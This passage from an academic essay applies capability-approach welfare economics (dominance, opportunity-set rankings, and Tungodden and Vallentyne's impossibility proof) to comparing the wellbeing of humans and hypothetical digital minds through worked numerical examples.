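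This effect is large in real data. *A Poset-Generalizability Method for Human Development Indicators* (Comim, 2021) compared 154 countries on income per head, life satisfaction, the United Nations' Human Development Index, and how quickly they ratified eleven human rights agreements. The longest chain of countries, each dominating the next, had 11 members, and the largest level held 27 countries. Without the rights measure, there were 21 levels rather than 11, and fewer pairs went unranked. Argentina had been on the top level because of its high rights score rather than its other scores. If missing functionings count as zero, Eli's M2 similarly prevents any human from dominating Eli.

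A comparison that drops the unshared dimensions may still partly reflect them, because they affect the shared ones. Hungry people find it harder to study and to keep up with friends, so a famine would probably lower Ana's A and L as well as her N. How much of the harm appears in A and L would vary, and some of it might not appear at all. The comparison reliably shows who has more affiliation and learning, which may be all that a charity running schools and social clubs needs, but it doesn't establish who is better off overall.

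### Comparisons that go in a circle

With more kinds of mind, different pairs may share different dimensions. Comparing each pair on all the dimensions it shares uses as much information as possible, but it can cause problems. The following example has three minds and three dimensions, d1, d2 and d3, and each mind lacks one of them.

| | d1 | d2 | d3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | – |
| Q | – | 1 | 2 |
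| R | 2 | – | 1 |

P and Q share only d2, where P is ahead by 2 to 1. Q and R share only d3, where Q is ahead by 2 to 1. R and P share only d1, where R is ahead by 2 to 1. So P ranks above Q, Q above R, and R above P. This ranking is not transitive, so it isn't a partial ordering. Someone who wants to help the worst off of the three can't use it to identify them, because each ranks above one of the others.

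The same problem arises in databases. Khalefa, Mokbel and Levandoski (2008), in *Skyline Query Processing for Incomplete Data*, studied searches for items that no other item dominates, such as hotels that no other hotel beats on both price and distance. Some records lack values, as when each user of a film website rates only some of the films. If the search compares each pair of items only on the values both have, three items can dominate one another in a circle, and the search then rejects all of them.

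Khalefa and colleagues considered filling every gap with minus infinity, which removes the circles but loses some rankings, much as filling gaps with zeros does for Ana and Dex. They also sorted items into groups with the same gaps. Transitivity holds within each group, as it does among humans or among digital minds, but comparisons between groups can still go in a circle. Their gaps stand for unrecorded values, so finding the missing film ratings would remove the circle. Dex's gap can't be filled this way because Dex has no level of nourishment.

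Rankings among only humans and digital minds cannot form a circle if all humans have N, A and L and all digital minds have A, L and M. Every ranking, within a kind or between kinds, requires the higher-ranked being to have at least as much affiliation and learning as the lower-ranked one. A ranking between kinds also requires it to have more of at least one of them. A circle that included both kinds would therefore require someone to have more affiliation or learning than they themselves have, which is impossible.

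Transitivity can still fail. Ana, at (A6, L5), ranks above a digital mind at (A5, L5), which ranks above another human at (A4, L5). But if Ana has N8 and the other human has N9, neither dominates the other, so the evaluator leaves the two humans unranked.

Using one fixed list of dimensions for every comparison removes both problems, because dominance on a fixed list is always transitive. If the list contains only the dimensions that all the minds share, it may be very short. P, Q and R have no dimension in common, so they cannot be compared. If the list contains all three dimensions and missing functionings score zero, they can be compared, but every pair is unranked.

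A short common list also affects comparisons that were easy before. Suppose a mind that can learn but cannot have friends joins the four in the example. Only learning is now common to everyone. Ana and Ben both have L5, so they now tie, although neither life has changed and Ana still eats better and has more friends than Ben. Using the common list to rank all kinds consistently therefore means ignoring a clear difference between two humans.

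### Things that are good for some and bad for others

All of these comparisons assume that more of each functioning is better. Sen noted that something always bad, such as pain, causes no trouble, since an evaluator can count less of it as an improvement. A "mixed" object, which people value positively in some circumstances and negatively in others, is harder to handle. If a dimension is mixed, someone must decide whether more of it is an advantage or a drawback before using dominance to compare sets. Agreeing on a list of functionings would then no longer be separate from the rest of the evaluation.

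Sen expected this to be a smaller problem for functionings than for goods, because most mixed objects are only means to something else. A thick coat is welcome in winter and a burden in summer, but being at a comfortable temperature is good in both. An evaluator can often find something that is good in every case by "going deeper", as Sen put it, from the object to what it does.

This advice relies on people having similar needs despite their varied circumstances. Radically different minds may also differ in their needs. Humans generally do badly without company, but someone could design a digital mind that finds contact with others distressing in itself. If all digital minds were like that, Dex's A7 would be a burden and Ana would be ahead on affiliation. Dex would then no longer dominate Ana on the shared dimensions, nor would it dominate Eli, which has less contact.

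An evaluator could replace affiliation with "having as much company as suits one", which would be good for sociable and solitary minds alike. A program that prefers solitude and a woman with many close friends might both reach the top of that scale. But to assign the levels, the evaluator would need to know how much company suits each mind. If Shulman and Bostrom are right that designers could choose a digital mind's preferences, that amount could differ between digital minds.

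### How many pairs dominance ranks in practice

Foster and colleagues counted the pairs that dominance could rank in several published indices. The best known is the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. In the 2004 data for 177 countries, dominance ranked 10,875 of the 15,576 pairs, or 69.8 per cent. Among the top ten countries, which were similar, it ranked only 4 of the 45 pairs. For example, it ranked Australia above Sweden because Australia was ahead on all three dimensions. Ireland's overall score exceeded Canada's by about as much as Australia's exceeded Sweden's, but dominance could not rank Ireland and Canada because Canada was ahead on health.

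Other studies have compared individuals. In *Non-parametric well-being comparisons*, Decancq and Nys (2018) surveyed 2,260 people in the United States about their consumption and health, and found that dominance ranked 54.8 per cent of pairs. A stricter criterion that also took account of each person's preferences ranked only about a fifth.

The table compares these results, and others from Foster and colleagues, with the share of pairs that dominance would rank if the dimensions were independent and had no ties. The environmental index appears three times because its publishers group the same underlying data into two, six or ten dimensions.

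| Data | Dimensions | Pairs ranked | Pairs ranked if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 1998 | 3 | 73.2% | 25% |
| Human Development Index, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% | 25% |
| US survey of consumption and health | 2 | 54.8% | 50% |
| Environmental Performance Index | 2 | 47.4% | 50% |
| Environmental Performance Index | 6 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Environmental Performance Index | 10 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
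| Index of Economic Freedom | 10 | 6.5% | 0.2% |

Dominance can rank many pairs of countries on the Human Development Index because countries with healthier people also tend to have richer and better-educated people. Foster and colleagues measured this tendency with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs on which two dimensions agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total. It runs from −1 to 1. With two dimensions and no ties, the share of pairs that dominance can rank is exactly (tau + 1)/2. The two-dimensional environmental index has a tau of −0.053, so dominance can rank 47.4 per cent of its pairs. With more dimensions, applying the formula to the lowest tau between any two of them gives an upper limit on the share. The lowest tau for the 2004 Human Development Index is 0.55, so dominance could not have ranked more than about 78 per cent of pairs.

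They also showed that adding dimensions does not by itself reduce the share of pairs that dominance can rank. Listing education twice would leave every dominance ranking unchanged, because both entries would order every pair the same way. Splitting a dimension into parts reduces the share only when the parts order some pairs differently.

If missing functionings score zero, dominance cannot rank a human with some nourishment against a digital mind with some control over its copies, because the human scores higher on nourishment (N) and the digital mind scores higher on control over copies (M). Among 50 such humans and 50 such digital minds there are 4,950 pairs, 2,500 of which match a human with a digital mind. Dominance could therefore rank at most the other 2,450, or 49 per cent of all pairs.

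## Comparing sets of opportunities

The bundles compared so far are the lives that Ana, Ben, Dex and Eli actually lead, but their capabilities also include the lives they could lead instead. Sen imagined someone who can choose among four styles of life, A, B, C and D, and chooses A. If B, C and D then become unavailable, one could say that her standard of living hasn't changed, since she still lives A, but Sen thought it "not absurd" to argue that she has lost something. Comparing bundles can't reveal that loss, because hers is the same before and after.

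One way to account for the freedom to choose is to give some value to the options a person passes over. Sen also suggested describing the person's life more finely, so that choosing A when B is available is a different "refined" functioning from choosing A when B isn't. Fasting would then be a different functioning from starving. Both approaches require some way to judge how much better it is to choose A from four options than to have only A.

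To test the rules for comparing sets, suppose that Ana and Dex each have two options. The first is the life each leads in the running example, and the second is a further assumption. The results for these sets follow from the numbers.

| | N: nourishment | A: affiliation | L: learning | M: control over stored state and copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, staying at home | 8 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Ana, going to university | 6 | 4 | 8 | – |
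| Dex, doing research | – | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Dex, teaching | – | 9 | 6 | 5 |

### Inclusion

The least controversial rule ranks one set above another if the first contains everything in the second and something more. By this rule, the person in Sen's example, whose options shrank from {A, B, C, D} to {A}, has lost freedom. The rule needs no weights or information about anyone's preferences, but it leaves two sets unranked whenever each has an option the other lacks. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, calls this incompleteness "severe".

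Two humans rarely have exactly the same bundles open to them. *Characterizations of Social Choice Correspondences Based on Equality of Capabilities* (Sakamoto, 2017) assumes that anyone who can reach a bundle can also reach every bundle with lower levels, as Ana could eat less if she wanted to. If Ana can reach (N5, A4, L5), and that is the best life open to Ben, her set contains his.

Ana and Dex have no bundle in common, because all of Ana's options have a level of nourishment and none of Dex's do. If we score the dashes as zeros and add all the lower bundles, their sets overlap, but neither contains the other, because only Ana can reach N8 and only Dex can reach M6. Adding more options of the same kind would not change this.

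### Counting the options

Counting the options ranks every pair of finite sets. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that it is the only rule that satisfies three axioms:

- *Simple Anonymity*: any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, whatever the options are.
- *Simple Strict Monotonicity*: having two options offers more freedom than having only one of them.
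- *Simple Independence*: if an option belongs to neither of two sets, adding it to both leaves their ranking unchanged, and so does taking it away again.

The proof also assumes that the ranking is transitive, but not that it is complete. Gotoh and Yoshihara (2013) point out in *Securing Basic Well-being for All* that completeness typically follows from the axioms in this line of research.

The proof first shows that sets of the same size, such as {a, b} and {c, d}, offer equal freedom. By Anonymity, {a} and {c} offer equal freedom, so {a, b} and {b, c} also do, since b is added to both. Likewise, {b} and {d} offer equal freedom, so adding c to both makes {b, c} rank equally with {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} ranks equally with {c, d}. The same steps show that all sets of three rank equally, then all sets of four, and so on. Strict Monotonicity ranks {a, b} above {a}, and Independence extends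 this to larger sets, so an extra option always adds freedom. A set of five options therefore ranks above a set of three, because it ranks above any three of its own options, and those three rank equally with the smaller set.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". Foster weakened their axioms to find out which one leads to counting. If an extra option may leave freedom unchanged but not reduce it, one other rule becomes possible, which ranks all sets as equal. Suppose, in addition, that a set offering at least as much freedom as another must still do so when the same option is added to both, but not necessarily when an option is removed from both. The possible rules are then those that count options up to some limit. With a limit of two, for example, two options are better than one, but three are no better than two. None of these rules depends on what the options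 are like, and Foster concludes that Anonymity is the key axiom.

Sen rejected the idea behind Anonymity because he thought freedom depends on how good the options are as well as how many there are. If x is better than y, and y is better than z, he ranked {x, z} above {y, z}, and {x} above {y}. He argued that freedom is partly about what a person would choose if she could have either x or y. Foster defends counting options when an evaluator knows only that they differ. But evaluators often know what people prefer, and then a supporter of Anonymity has to explain why evaluators should ignore those preferences.

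Counting options makes Ana and Dex equal, with two each, but only because of how the table divides up their lives. Suppose Dex could keep its stored state in any of a thousand data centres, and the choice made no other difference to it. If each location is a separate option, Dex has 2,000 options and Ana has 2. Eli could overtake Ana in the same way without gaining a friend or learning anything new. Ana's count could also be raised by listing a thousand possible breakfasts as separate options. Capping the count at two would remove these differences by making them all equal again.

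Foster mentions a proposal to measure how varied the options are instead of counting them. The data centres would then add almost nothing. But Ana's two lives differ by two units of nourishment, and Dex's differ by one unit of control over copies. To say whose options are more varied, an evaluator would need to decide how the sizes of these differences compare.

### The best option

Economists usually value a set by its best option, assuming that people will choose it. By this rule, the person in Sen's example loses nothing if A was the best of her four options.

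Foster derives the rule from axioms too. He replaces Anonymity with the assumption that single-option sets rank as the person's preferences rank the options. He also assumes that extra options never reduce freedom, and that a set at least as good as each of two others is at least as good as those two combined. Suppose Ana prefers home to university. Then {home} is at least as good as {home} and as {university}, so it is at least as good as {home, university}. That larger set is also at least as good as {home}, because it only adds an option, so the two sets rank equally. Foster's full proof uses the half of Independence that concerns adding options.

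To apply this rule to Ana and Dex, an evaluator has to rank the individual lives open to them. With equal weights and zeros for the dashes, Ana scores 19 at home and 18 at university, while Dex scores 22 for research and 20 for teaching. The rule therefore compares the same two bundles as before, so the extra options don't affect the result, which still depends on the unit of nourishment.

An evaluator could also value a set by the option its owner chooses. This gives the same result as valuing the set by its best option if people choose what the evaluator thinks best. But if the evaluator is measuring nourishment, the man who fasts would get a high score for his best option, which is to eat, and a low score for the option he chose.

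All of this assumes that people make their own choices. Foster describes a graduate called Jill whose society removes most occupations from her options, or whose job a government official picks. He also points out that if a mortal enemy picked from someone's set, only the worst option would matter, so adding options could only hurt. A digital mind may be in Jill's position if its operator decides what it does. Research and teaching would then be two things the operator could make Dex do, so we would learn little about Dex's freedom from them.

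Some rules consider both the quality and the number of options, including one that Sen proposed. It ranks one set at least as high as a second if we can pair each option in the second with a different option in the first that is at least as good. Foster estimates that this rule leaves about 15 per cent of comparisons between sets undecided when there are five possible options and a person's preferences rank them without ties. If we consider only affiliation (A) and learning (L), the rule ranks Dex's set above Ana's without weighting the two. Dex's research (A7, L9) scores higher on both than Ana's university life (A4, L8), and Dex's teaching (A9, L6) scores higher on both than her life at home (A6, L5). This comparison leaves out nourishment and control over copies.

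### Several possible preferences

Foster argues that the options a person doesn't end up choosing can matter because people often don't know in advance what they will choose. If someone does know, it is hard to say why her other options should matter. Suppose Jill must choose her training before she knows whether she will prefer teaching or civil engineering. Having both options is then better than having only one. One set has at least as much *effective freedom* as another if, for every preference she might turn out to have, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best option.

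Comparing effective freedom can rank sets even when the preferences never agree about any two options. In Foster's example, Kamala wants Bollywood films with dancing and no fighting on some nights, and the reverse on others. From best to worst, she ranks four films w, x, y, z on a dancing night and z, y, x, w on a fighting night. The pair {w, z} offers more effective freedom than {x, y} because it contains her favourite film for each mood.

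If Kamala had only one possible preference, effective freedom would be the same as the best-option rule. If she might have any preference, it would be the same as inclusion, since any film might be her favourite. Foster also extends effective freedom to a complete ranking by counting the options that a set "effectively" includes, meaning those it can match or beat under every possible preference. When every preference is possible, that count is the number of options in the set, as in Pattanaik and Xu's rule.

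Sen's version is stricter because it requires one option that is at least as good as everything in the other set under all the preferences, so it cannot rank {w, z} against {x, y}. Foster thinks this suits someone who has to choose an option before finding out what she prefers. Kenneth Arrow proposed giving each preference a probability and averaging the values of the best options. In Foster's version of the film example, w is worth 5 on a dancing night and −5 on a fighting night, and z is worth −3 and 3. If the two kinds of night are equally likely, either film alone averages 0. Having both averages 4, because Kamala can pick w on dancing nights and z on fighting nights.

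Jill and Kamala each compare sets that they could have themselves. To compare Ana's set with Dex's, an evaluator would have to apply the same list of preferences to both. If one preference on the list uses equal weights and another gives nourishment double weight, Dex's set ranks higher under the first and Ana's under the second, so neither has more effective freedom.

If each mind's own preferences determine which of its options matter, a designer can change the comparison by choosing those preferences. Suppose someone builds Dex so that it will always prefer research. Dex would lose no effective freedom if it could no longer teach, whereas Ana would lose some if she could no longer go to university and might later want to. If a designer gave a mind only one option and a fixed desire for it, adding options would not increase its effective freedom.

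### Reference bundles and targets

Other economists use a reference bundle instead of preferences. *Capability Sets as the Basis of a New Measure of Human Development* (Gaertner and Xu, 2006) uses the bundle to represent the direction in which a society is developing, and allows for uncertainty about that direction. *Reference-dependent rankings of sets in characteristics space* (Gaertner and Xu, 2011) examines how a set expands from a reference point in appropriate directions. *Evaluating sets of objects in characteristics space* (Gaertner, 2011) also allows for satiation, where more of something stops being better.

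A simple measure of this type sets the reference bundle at level 1 on each relevant dimension and scores a being by how many times over it could achieve that bundle. If the dimensions are N, A and L, Ana scores 5 by staying at home, where her lowest level on these dimensions is 5. Dex scores 0 because it has no nourishment. The table gives the scores for four reference bundles, again counting dashes as zeros.

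| Dimensions in the reference bundle | Ana | Dex |
|---|---|---|
| N, A, L | 5 | 0 |
| A, L, M | 0 | 6 |
| A, L | 5 | 7 |
| N, A, L, M | 0 | 0 |

Ana ranks higher if the reference bundle is based on human life, and Dex does if it is based on digital life. If the bundle includes every dimension, both score zero, because each lacks one of them. Gaertner and Xu's allowance for uncertainty makes sense for a society that doesn't know whether schooling or health will matter more to it. But for Ana and Dex, uncertainty about the direction leaves open which ranks higher.

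One can also measure how close a set comes to an ideal bundle. *Ranking opportunity sets in the space of functionings* does this with straight-line distance. If the ideal is 10 on all four dimensions, Dex's closest option is about 11.2 away and Ana's about 12.0, so Dex ranks higher. But someone might think a mind needs no more than M6. With that ideal, Ana is about 9.0 away and Dex about 10.5, so Ana ranks higher.

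### What everyone can achieve

An evaluator can compare whole populations, as well as individuals, by looking at the *common capability set*, which contains only the bundles open to everyone in a population. *Ranking opportunity profiles on the basis of the common opportunities* (Herrero, Iturbe-Ormaetxe and Nieto, 1998) uses this set to rank populations. One way to pursue equality of capability is to make the common set as large as possible. Another is to make each person's set equally valuable.

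Sakamoto shows that equalizing the value of people's capability sets can require a different policy from enlarging the set of options they all share. In his example, three people convert money into two functionings, getting to places and communicating with people who use only spoken language. One has no disability and gains one unit of either functioning for each unit of money. The second has a hearing impairment and pays nine times as much for communication, and the third has a visual impairment and pays nine times as much for getting around. If there are 77 units of money to divide, and we value a set by the largest product of the two functionings that its owner can reach, equal values require giving 11 units to the person without a disability and 33 to each of the others. The person without a disability can then achieve every combination of functionings that the other two share, with money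 left over. Moving some of that money to the other two therefore enlarges the set all three share, and one division that makes it as large as possible is 7, 35 and 35.

The person without a disability now has the set with the lowest value. An evaluator might want a measure of value on which perfectly equal sets are always preferable to sets that merely have equal value. Fleurbaey (2007), in *Living standards and capabilities*, found this condition "rather demanding".

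The common set for Ana and Dex is empty. If we score the dashes as zeros and add all the lower bundles, the common set contains (N0, A6, L5, M0), (N0, A4, L8, M0) and everything below them. In all these bundles, Ana has no food and Dex has no control over its copies. As with comparisons on the shared dimensions alone, a famine that lowered only Ana's nourishment would not change the result, so a government that tried only to enlarge the common set would have no reason to send her food.

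Echávarri and Permanyer (2008), in *Ranking profiles of capability sets*, also consider bundles that only some people share. For each number *k* up to the size of the population, they find the bundles open to at least *k* people, then compare the resulting sets in a fixed order of priority. In a population of 80 humans and 20 digital minds, where dashes mark missing functionings, any bundle open to more than 20 members is a human one. If the most widely shared bundles came first, improvements for digital minds would count only when the human bundles were tied.

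Gotoh and Yoshihara avoid a common set by dividing the population into groups. They assume that an evaluator can compare people within a group but not across groups, and each group has its own minimum level of wellbeing. They had in mind people with disabilities and victims of historical injustice, but humans and digital minds could also be two such groups. A group prefers a policy that brings its worst-off members up to the minimum over one that doesn't, and it expresses no preference if they are above the minimum either way. Society gives priority to a disadvantaged group's view unless another group holds the opposite one. Gotoh and Yoshihara prove that, under certain conditions, a rule can do this and also respect any improvement that every individual agrees on. One condition is that closer scrutiny could resolve the comparisons a group has left open.

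Suppose the human minimum is N6 and the digital minimum is M1. Ben, at N5, is below his group's minimum, while Eli, at M2, is above its own. The humans prefer a policy of feeding Ben and the digital minds express no preference, so society can help Ben without comparing him to Eli. If the digital minimum were M3, Eli would also be below its group's minimum. If society could then afford to help only one of them, the two groups would want opposite policies, and neither would have priority.

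## When dominance conflicts with what each mind values

Dominance seems neutral between ways of life, since people who weigh the dimensions differently can still agree on its rankings.

That agreement is about bundles, but an evaluator has to compare the beings who hold them. In *Liberal Resourcism*, Tungodden and Vallentyne describe two people with different tastes in fruit. One has 100 oranges and 1 apple, and cares almost only about apples. The other has 99 oranges and no apples, and cares almost only about oranges. Both would choose the first bundle over the second, and dominance ranks its owner higher. But she has very little of what she wants, while the orange lover has plenty. Tungodden and Vallentyne conclude that a theory neutral between people's ideas of a good life cannot rank the apple lover higher just because she has more of each fruit.

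Someone might reply that a single apple could make an apple lover very happy. The example relies on an intuition about how well off she is, but the main argument against dominance does not.

### The proof

Tungodden and Vallentyne count as a resource anything that contributes to a good life for at least one person, including capabilities. They don't assume that anyone can rank every pair of bundles, or that one person's wellbeing can be compared with another's. They prove that no ranking of beings and their bundles meets these three conditions:

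- *Interpersonal Dominance*: if one bundle has at least as much of everything as another, whoever holds the first is at least as well off as whoever holds the second.
- *Minimal Liberal Intrapersonal Advantage*: there can be two beings and two bundles such that one being is better off with the first bundle and the other being is better off with the second.
- *Consistency*: if A is at least as well off as B, B as C, and so on down a chain, the last in the chain is not better off than the first. If any link in the chain is "better off", the last is not even as well off as the first.

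The second condition lets each being's own values affect how well off it is, if only in a single case.

To see how the conditions conflict, suppose that Ana counts a unit of affiliation (A) as worth two units of learning (L), and Dex counts a unit of learning as worth two of affiliation. These weights are a further assumption, and the results for Ana and Dex in the rest of this section follow from them. Ana scores (A8, L4) at 20 and (A4, L8) at 16, while Dex scores them at 16 and 20. The scores show only how each of them orders bundles, so Ana's 20 and Dex's 20 need not be equally good. The proof has four steps:

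1. Dex with (A8, L4) is at least as well off as Ana with (A8, L4), by Interpersonal Dominance, since a bundle has at least as much of everything as itself.
2. Ana is better off with (A8, L4) than with (A4, L8), by her own values.
3. Ana with (A4, L8) is at least as well off as Dex with (A4, L8), by Interpersonal Dominance again.
4. Dex is better off with (A4, L8) than with (A8, L4), by its own values.

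The chain starts and ends with Dex holding (A8, L4), so Dex would have to be better off than itself. The same steps work for any two beings who disagree about how to rank two bundles.

Tungodden and Vallentyne also show that a plausible rule gives inconsistent rankings. The rule compares one person's bundles by that person's own values. Between two people, it ranks the one with the dominant bundle higher, and treats them as equally well off if neither bundle dominates. Suppose there are two goods, and the first person prefers (2, 4) to (3, 3), so she is better off with (2, 4). She is also better off with (3, 3) than a second person is with (3, 2), because her bundle dominates his. She should therefore be better off with (2, 4) than he is with (3, 2). But neither of those bundles dominates the other, so the rule treats the two people as equally well off.

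In that case, leaving the last pair unranked would remove the contradiction, but it would not help with the four-step proof, which never treats unranked bundles as equal.

### Weaker forms of dominance

Steps 1 and 3 compare two beings with the same bundle, so they need only the assumption that the same bundle makes everyone equally well off. Limiting Interpersonal Dominance to identical bundles therefore doesn't block the argument. A better idea is to apply dominance only when one bundle has more of something, and to require only that its holder be at least as well off. The principle then implies nothing about beings with identical bundles, so the four steps no longer follow.

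Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, found that this weaker form also conflicts with minimal relativism if the ranking is transitive and continuous. Minimal relativism is their term for a minimal respect for differences between individuals' evaluations or between communities' norms. As in Khmelnitskaya's theorem, continuity means that small enough changes in two bundles don't overturn the ranking of one above the other.

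Tungodden and Vallentyne weaken dominance still further, so that it applies only when one bundle has more of everything. They show that this version conflicts with the second condition, Consistency and continuity. Dex prefers (A4, L8) to (A8, L4), and small changes don't alter that, since it scores (A3.9, L7.9) at 19.7 and (A8.1, L4.1) at 16.3. The new chain runs as follows:

1. Dex with (A8.1, L4.1) has more of everything than Ana with (A8, L4), so Dex is at least as well off.
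2. Ana is better off with (A8, L4) than with (A4, L8).
3. Ana with (A4, L8) has more of everything than Dex with (A3.9, L7.9), so she is at least as well off.
4. Dex is better off with (A3.9, L7.9) than with (A8.1, L4.1), which returns the chain to its start.

Pattanaik and Xu's *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (2008) shows that the same structure appears outside welfare. In one example, taken from the philosopher Caspar Hare, someone judges cars by comfort and style. If one car is better on both, he ranks it higher. Otherwise he gives more weight to comfort when comparing two Mercedes and more weight to style when comparing two Bentleys. His preferences cannot be both transitive and continuous. In comparisons of wellbeing, the being who has the bundle corresponds to the make of car. The result would therefore also apply to an evaluator who thought affiliation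 matters more in a human life than in a digital one, whatever Ana and Dex themselves prefer.

Pattanaik and Xu prove another version that doesn't need transitivity. Suppose an evaluator thinks Ana with (A6, L5) is better off than Dex with the same bundle. If the ranking is continuous, Ana must still be better off than Dex after a small enough loss, say at (A5.9, L4.9). But Dex, still at (A6, L5), has more of everything, so even weak dominance makes Dex at least as well off as Ana.

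### When dominance makes everyone worse off by their own values

These contradictions affect policy decisions as well as rankings. The weak Pareto principle holds that a change is an improvement if everyone prefers it. Sen's intersection approach ranks one option above another only when all the relevant weightings do. *The indexing impasse* (Brun and Tungodden 1998) showed that this approach conflicts with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences. *Non-welfaristic theories of justice* (Brun and Tungodden 2004) is the published article on the same question.

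In *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) studied rules for ranking distributions of goods. One rule favours one distribution over another if their bundles can be matched one to one so that each bundle in the first is at least as large as its partner in the second, regardless of who holds them. Suppose Ana has (A8, L4) and Dex has (A4, L8), as each would wish. An alternative gives Ana (A4.1, L8.1) and Dex (A8.1, L4.1). The rule favours the alternative because both of its bundles are slightly larger than their partners. But Ana and Dex each score their original bundle at 20 and their new one at 16.3, so both would object.

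Fleurbaey and Trannoy found a similar conflict for a much more modest rule, which counts a transfer as an improvement only if it goes from someone with more to someone with less and the giver still has more afterward. They also showed that the conflict remains when only nearby distributions are compared, as long as preferences differ there.

They still think dominance is useful when an evaluator lacks reliable information about preferences, as with postgraduate education in countries that have no market for it. They also think it is useful when using that information would be wrong. For example, the black market for kidneys reveals what poor people would accept for a kidney and what rich people would pay, but they doubt this information should count in judging welfare.

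Either reason could apply to a digital mind, since its values may be unknown or a designer may have given it preferences that suit its owner. *Inequality, income, and well-being* (Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2013) answers part of this worry by defining preferences as well-informed and well-considered ideas about a good life, which people's choices don't always reveal. If Dex wants to learn only because its code prevents it from considering anything else, its wish doesn't meet that definition. The case for overriding dominance is then weaker, although Dex may still have other values that nobody has discovered.

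Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, proves that the conflict remains for capability sets, even though people can choose what suits them from a large enough set. He mentions the view, which the economist Kaushik Basu traced to the Chicago school, that two people who choose from the same set are equally well off whatever they prefer. Fleurbaey agrees that a badly composed set may be less harmful than a badly composed bundle, because it leaves some choice, but he sees no reason why people's preferences should not also shape the sets they are offered.

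### Minds that cannot have the same bundles

The four-step proof places Ana and Dex in the same life, and then in another, so it requires two bundles that both of them could have. If an evaluator considers only affiliation and learning, there are many such bundles and the proof applies. Dominance on the shared dimensions, which ranked Dex above Ana, Ana above Ben, and Ben above Eli, is therefore not neutral between their values. The contradiction appears only when the evaluator also applies the rule to all the other lives the four might have led, because their actual lives don't form a circle.

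Ana and Dex have no bundle in common over the full list of dimensions. Dominance with dashes never ranks one against the other, so it can't produce a circle that includes both. Two minds with no shared dimensions avoid the contradiction for the same reason. If one can only be nourished and the other can only control its copies, each may value its own lives in any way without affecting the other's position, but only because an evaluator has nothing to compare.

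Scoring the dashes as zeros brings the conflict back, because Ana and Dex could then both have (N0, A8, L4, M0) and (N0, A4, L8, M0). Ana would be starving in both, but she might still prefer the one with more friends, and that is enough for the proof.

The conflict also arises within each kind of mind. Ana and Ben share three dimensions, so if they weigh them differently, dominance is not a neutral rule for comparing them. Ana may well be better off than Ben, since she eats better and has more friends. But an evaluator can't justify that judgment with a general rule that whoever has at least as much of everything is at least as well off, unless the evaluator is willing to override what Ana or Ben values.

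### Comparing beings whose preferences match

Tungodden and Vallentyne repair dominance by restricting whom it compares. The simplest version applies only to beings with identical preferences. If Ana and Ben value nourishment, affiliation and learning in the same way, Ana is better off because her bundle dominates his. This avoids the contradiction but doesn't allow comparisons between beings with different preferences.

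A broader version also covers preferences that have the same structure but give different goods the same role. Suppose one person counts an orange as worth two apples, and another counts an apple as worth two oranges. Under this version, the first person with two apples and one orange is exactly as well off as the second with one apple and two oranges. Tungodden and Vallentyne argue that neutrality requires this because the two people differ only in which fruit they prefer.

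Ana and Dex match in this way if affiliation and learning are swapped, so Ana's (A6, L5) corresponds to (A5, L6) for Dex. Dex has (A7, L9), which is more of both, so Dex is better off on the shared dimensions, as ordinary dominance also implies.

The two methods can also disagree. Suppose each fruit lover values one piece of their favourite fruit as much as fifty of the other. The apple lover's 100 oranges and 1 apple correspond to 100 apples and 1 orange for the orange lover, who scores that bundle at 150. The orange lover's own 99 oranges score 4,950 on the same scale. By transitivity, the orange lover is better off, although the apple lover has more of each fruit.

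The units an evaluator starts with don't affect whether two sets of preferences match, because the definition requires a match only in some units. Suppose Ana still counts one unit of affiliation as two of learning, but Dex counts one unit of learning as eight of affiliation. If the evaluator doubles the size of the unit of affiliation, each of them counts one unit of their favourite dimension as four of the other. When both trade off two dimensions at constant rates, some change of unit always produces a match.

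Real preferences are rarely so simple. If Ana always traded at the same rate, but Dex cared less about each additional friend, no change of unit would make their preferences match. Tungodden and Vallentyne accept that relatively few people may have matching preferences, and that their theory therefore leaves many pairs unranked. They doubt that a looser match would do, because they see no basis for one in the idea of neutrality.

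They add in a note that a good with an upper limit can't take the role of a good without one. Nobody can have more than 24 hours of leisure in a day, but income has no such limit. If one person valued income as another valued leisure, an income of 30 units would correspond to 30 hours of leisure in a day, which is impossible.

This restriction matters when comparing humans with digital minds. If Shulman and Bostrom are right that digital minds could have more and deeper friendships than people can, Dex may be able to reach levels of affiliation that Ana can't. An evaluator could look for a match only among levels that both can reach, but that would exclude the lives in which digital minds differ most from people.

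Tungodden and Vallentyne consider only goods that both people can value. One could extend their idea by treating control over copies as Dex's equivalent of Ana's nourishment. Suppose Ana values a unit of nourishment as much as a unit of learning, and Dex values a unit of control over copies as much as a unit of affiliation. Ana's (N8, A6, L5) then corresponds to (A5, L6, M8) for Dex. Dex scores that bundle at 25 and its own at 31, so Dex ranks above Ana even with the unshared dimensions included.

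The extension has two weaknesses. First, a human body can use only so much food, but Dex might keep gaining at M20 or M50, in which case nourishment and control over copies don't have the same role. Second, the extension can leave the units undetermined. In the example, exchanging affiliation and learning for each other fixes how much nourishment corresponds to how much control. But if one mind wants only nourishment and the other wants only control over copies, their preferences match perfectly whether N8 corresponds to M4, M8 or M16, so we can't tell from the match which of them is better off.

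### One standard for every life

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to stop deferring to each being's values. Sen distinguished *self-evaluation*, which judges a life by the values of the person living it, from *standard-evaluation*, which judges it by standards accepted in a society. A single standard ranks any two bundles the same way for Ana and Dex, so dominance no longer leads to the contradiction.

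The drawback of a single accepted standard is that someone may count as better off after a change she considers a loss. If the standard gives affiliation and learning equal weight, moving Ana from (A8, L4) to (A6, L7) raises her score from 12 to 13. By her own weights, it falls from 20 to 19. Such cases may be rare among people who broadly agree. If humans and digital minds instead lived in separate societies with separate standards, the contradiction would return, with the two standards in place of Ana's and Dex's preferences, because Pattanaik and Xu's minimal relativism also covers differences between communities' norms.

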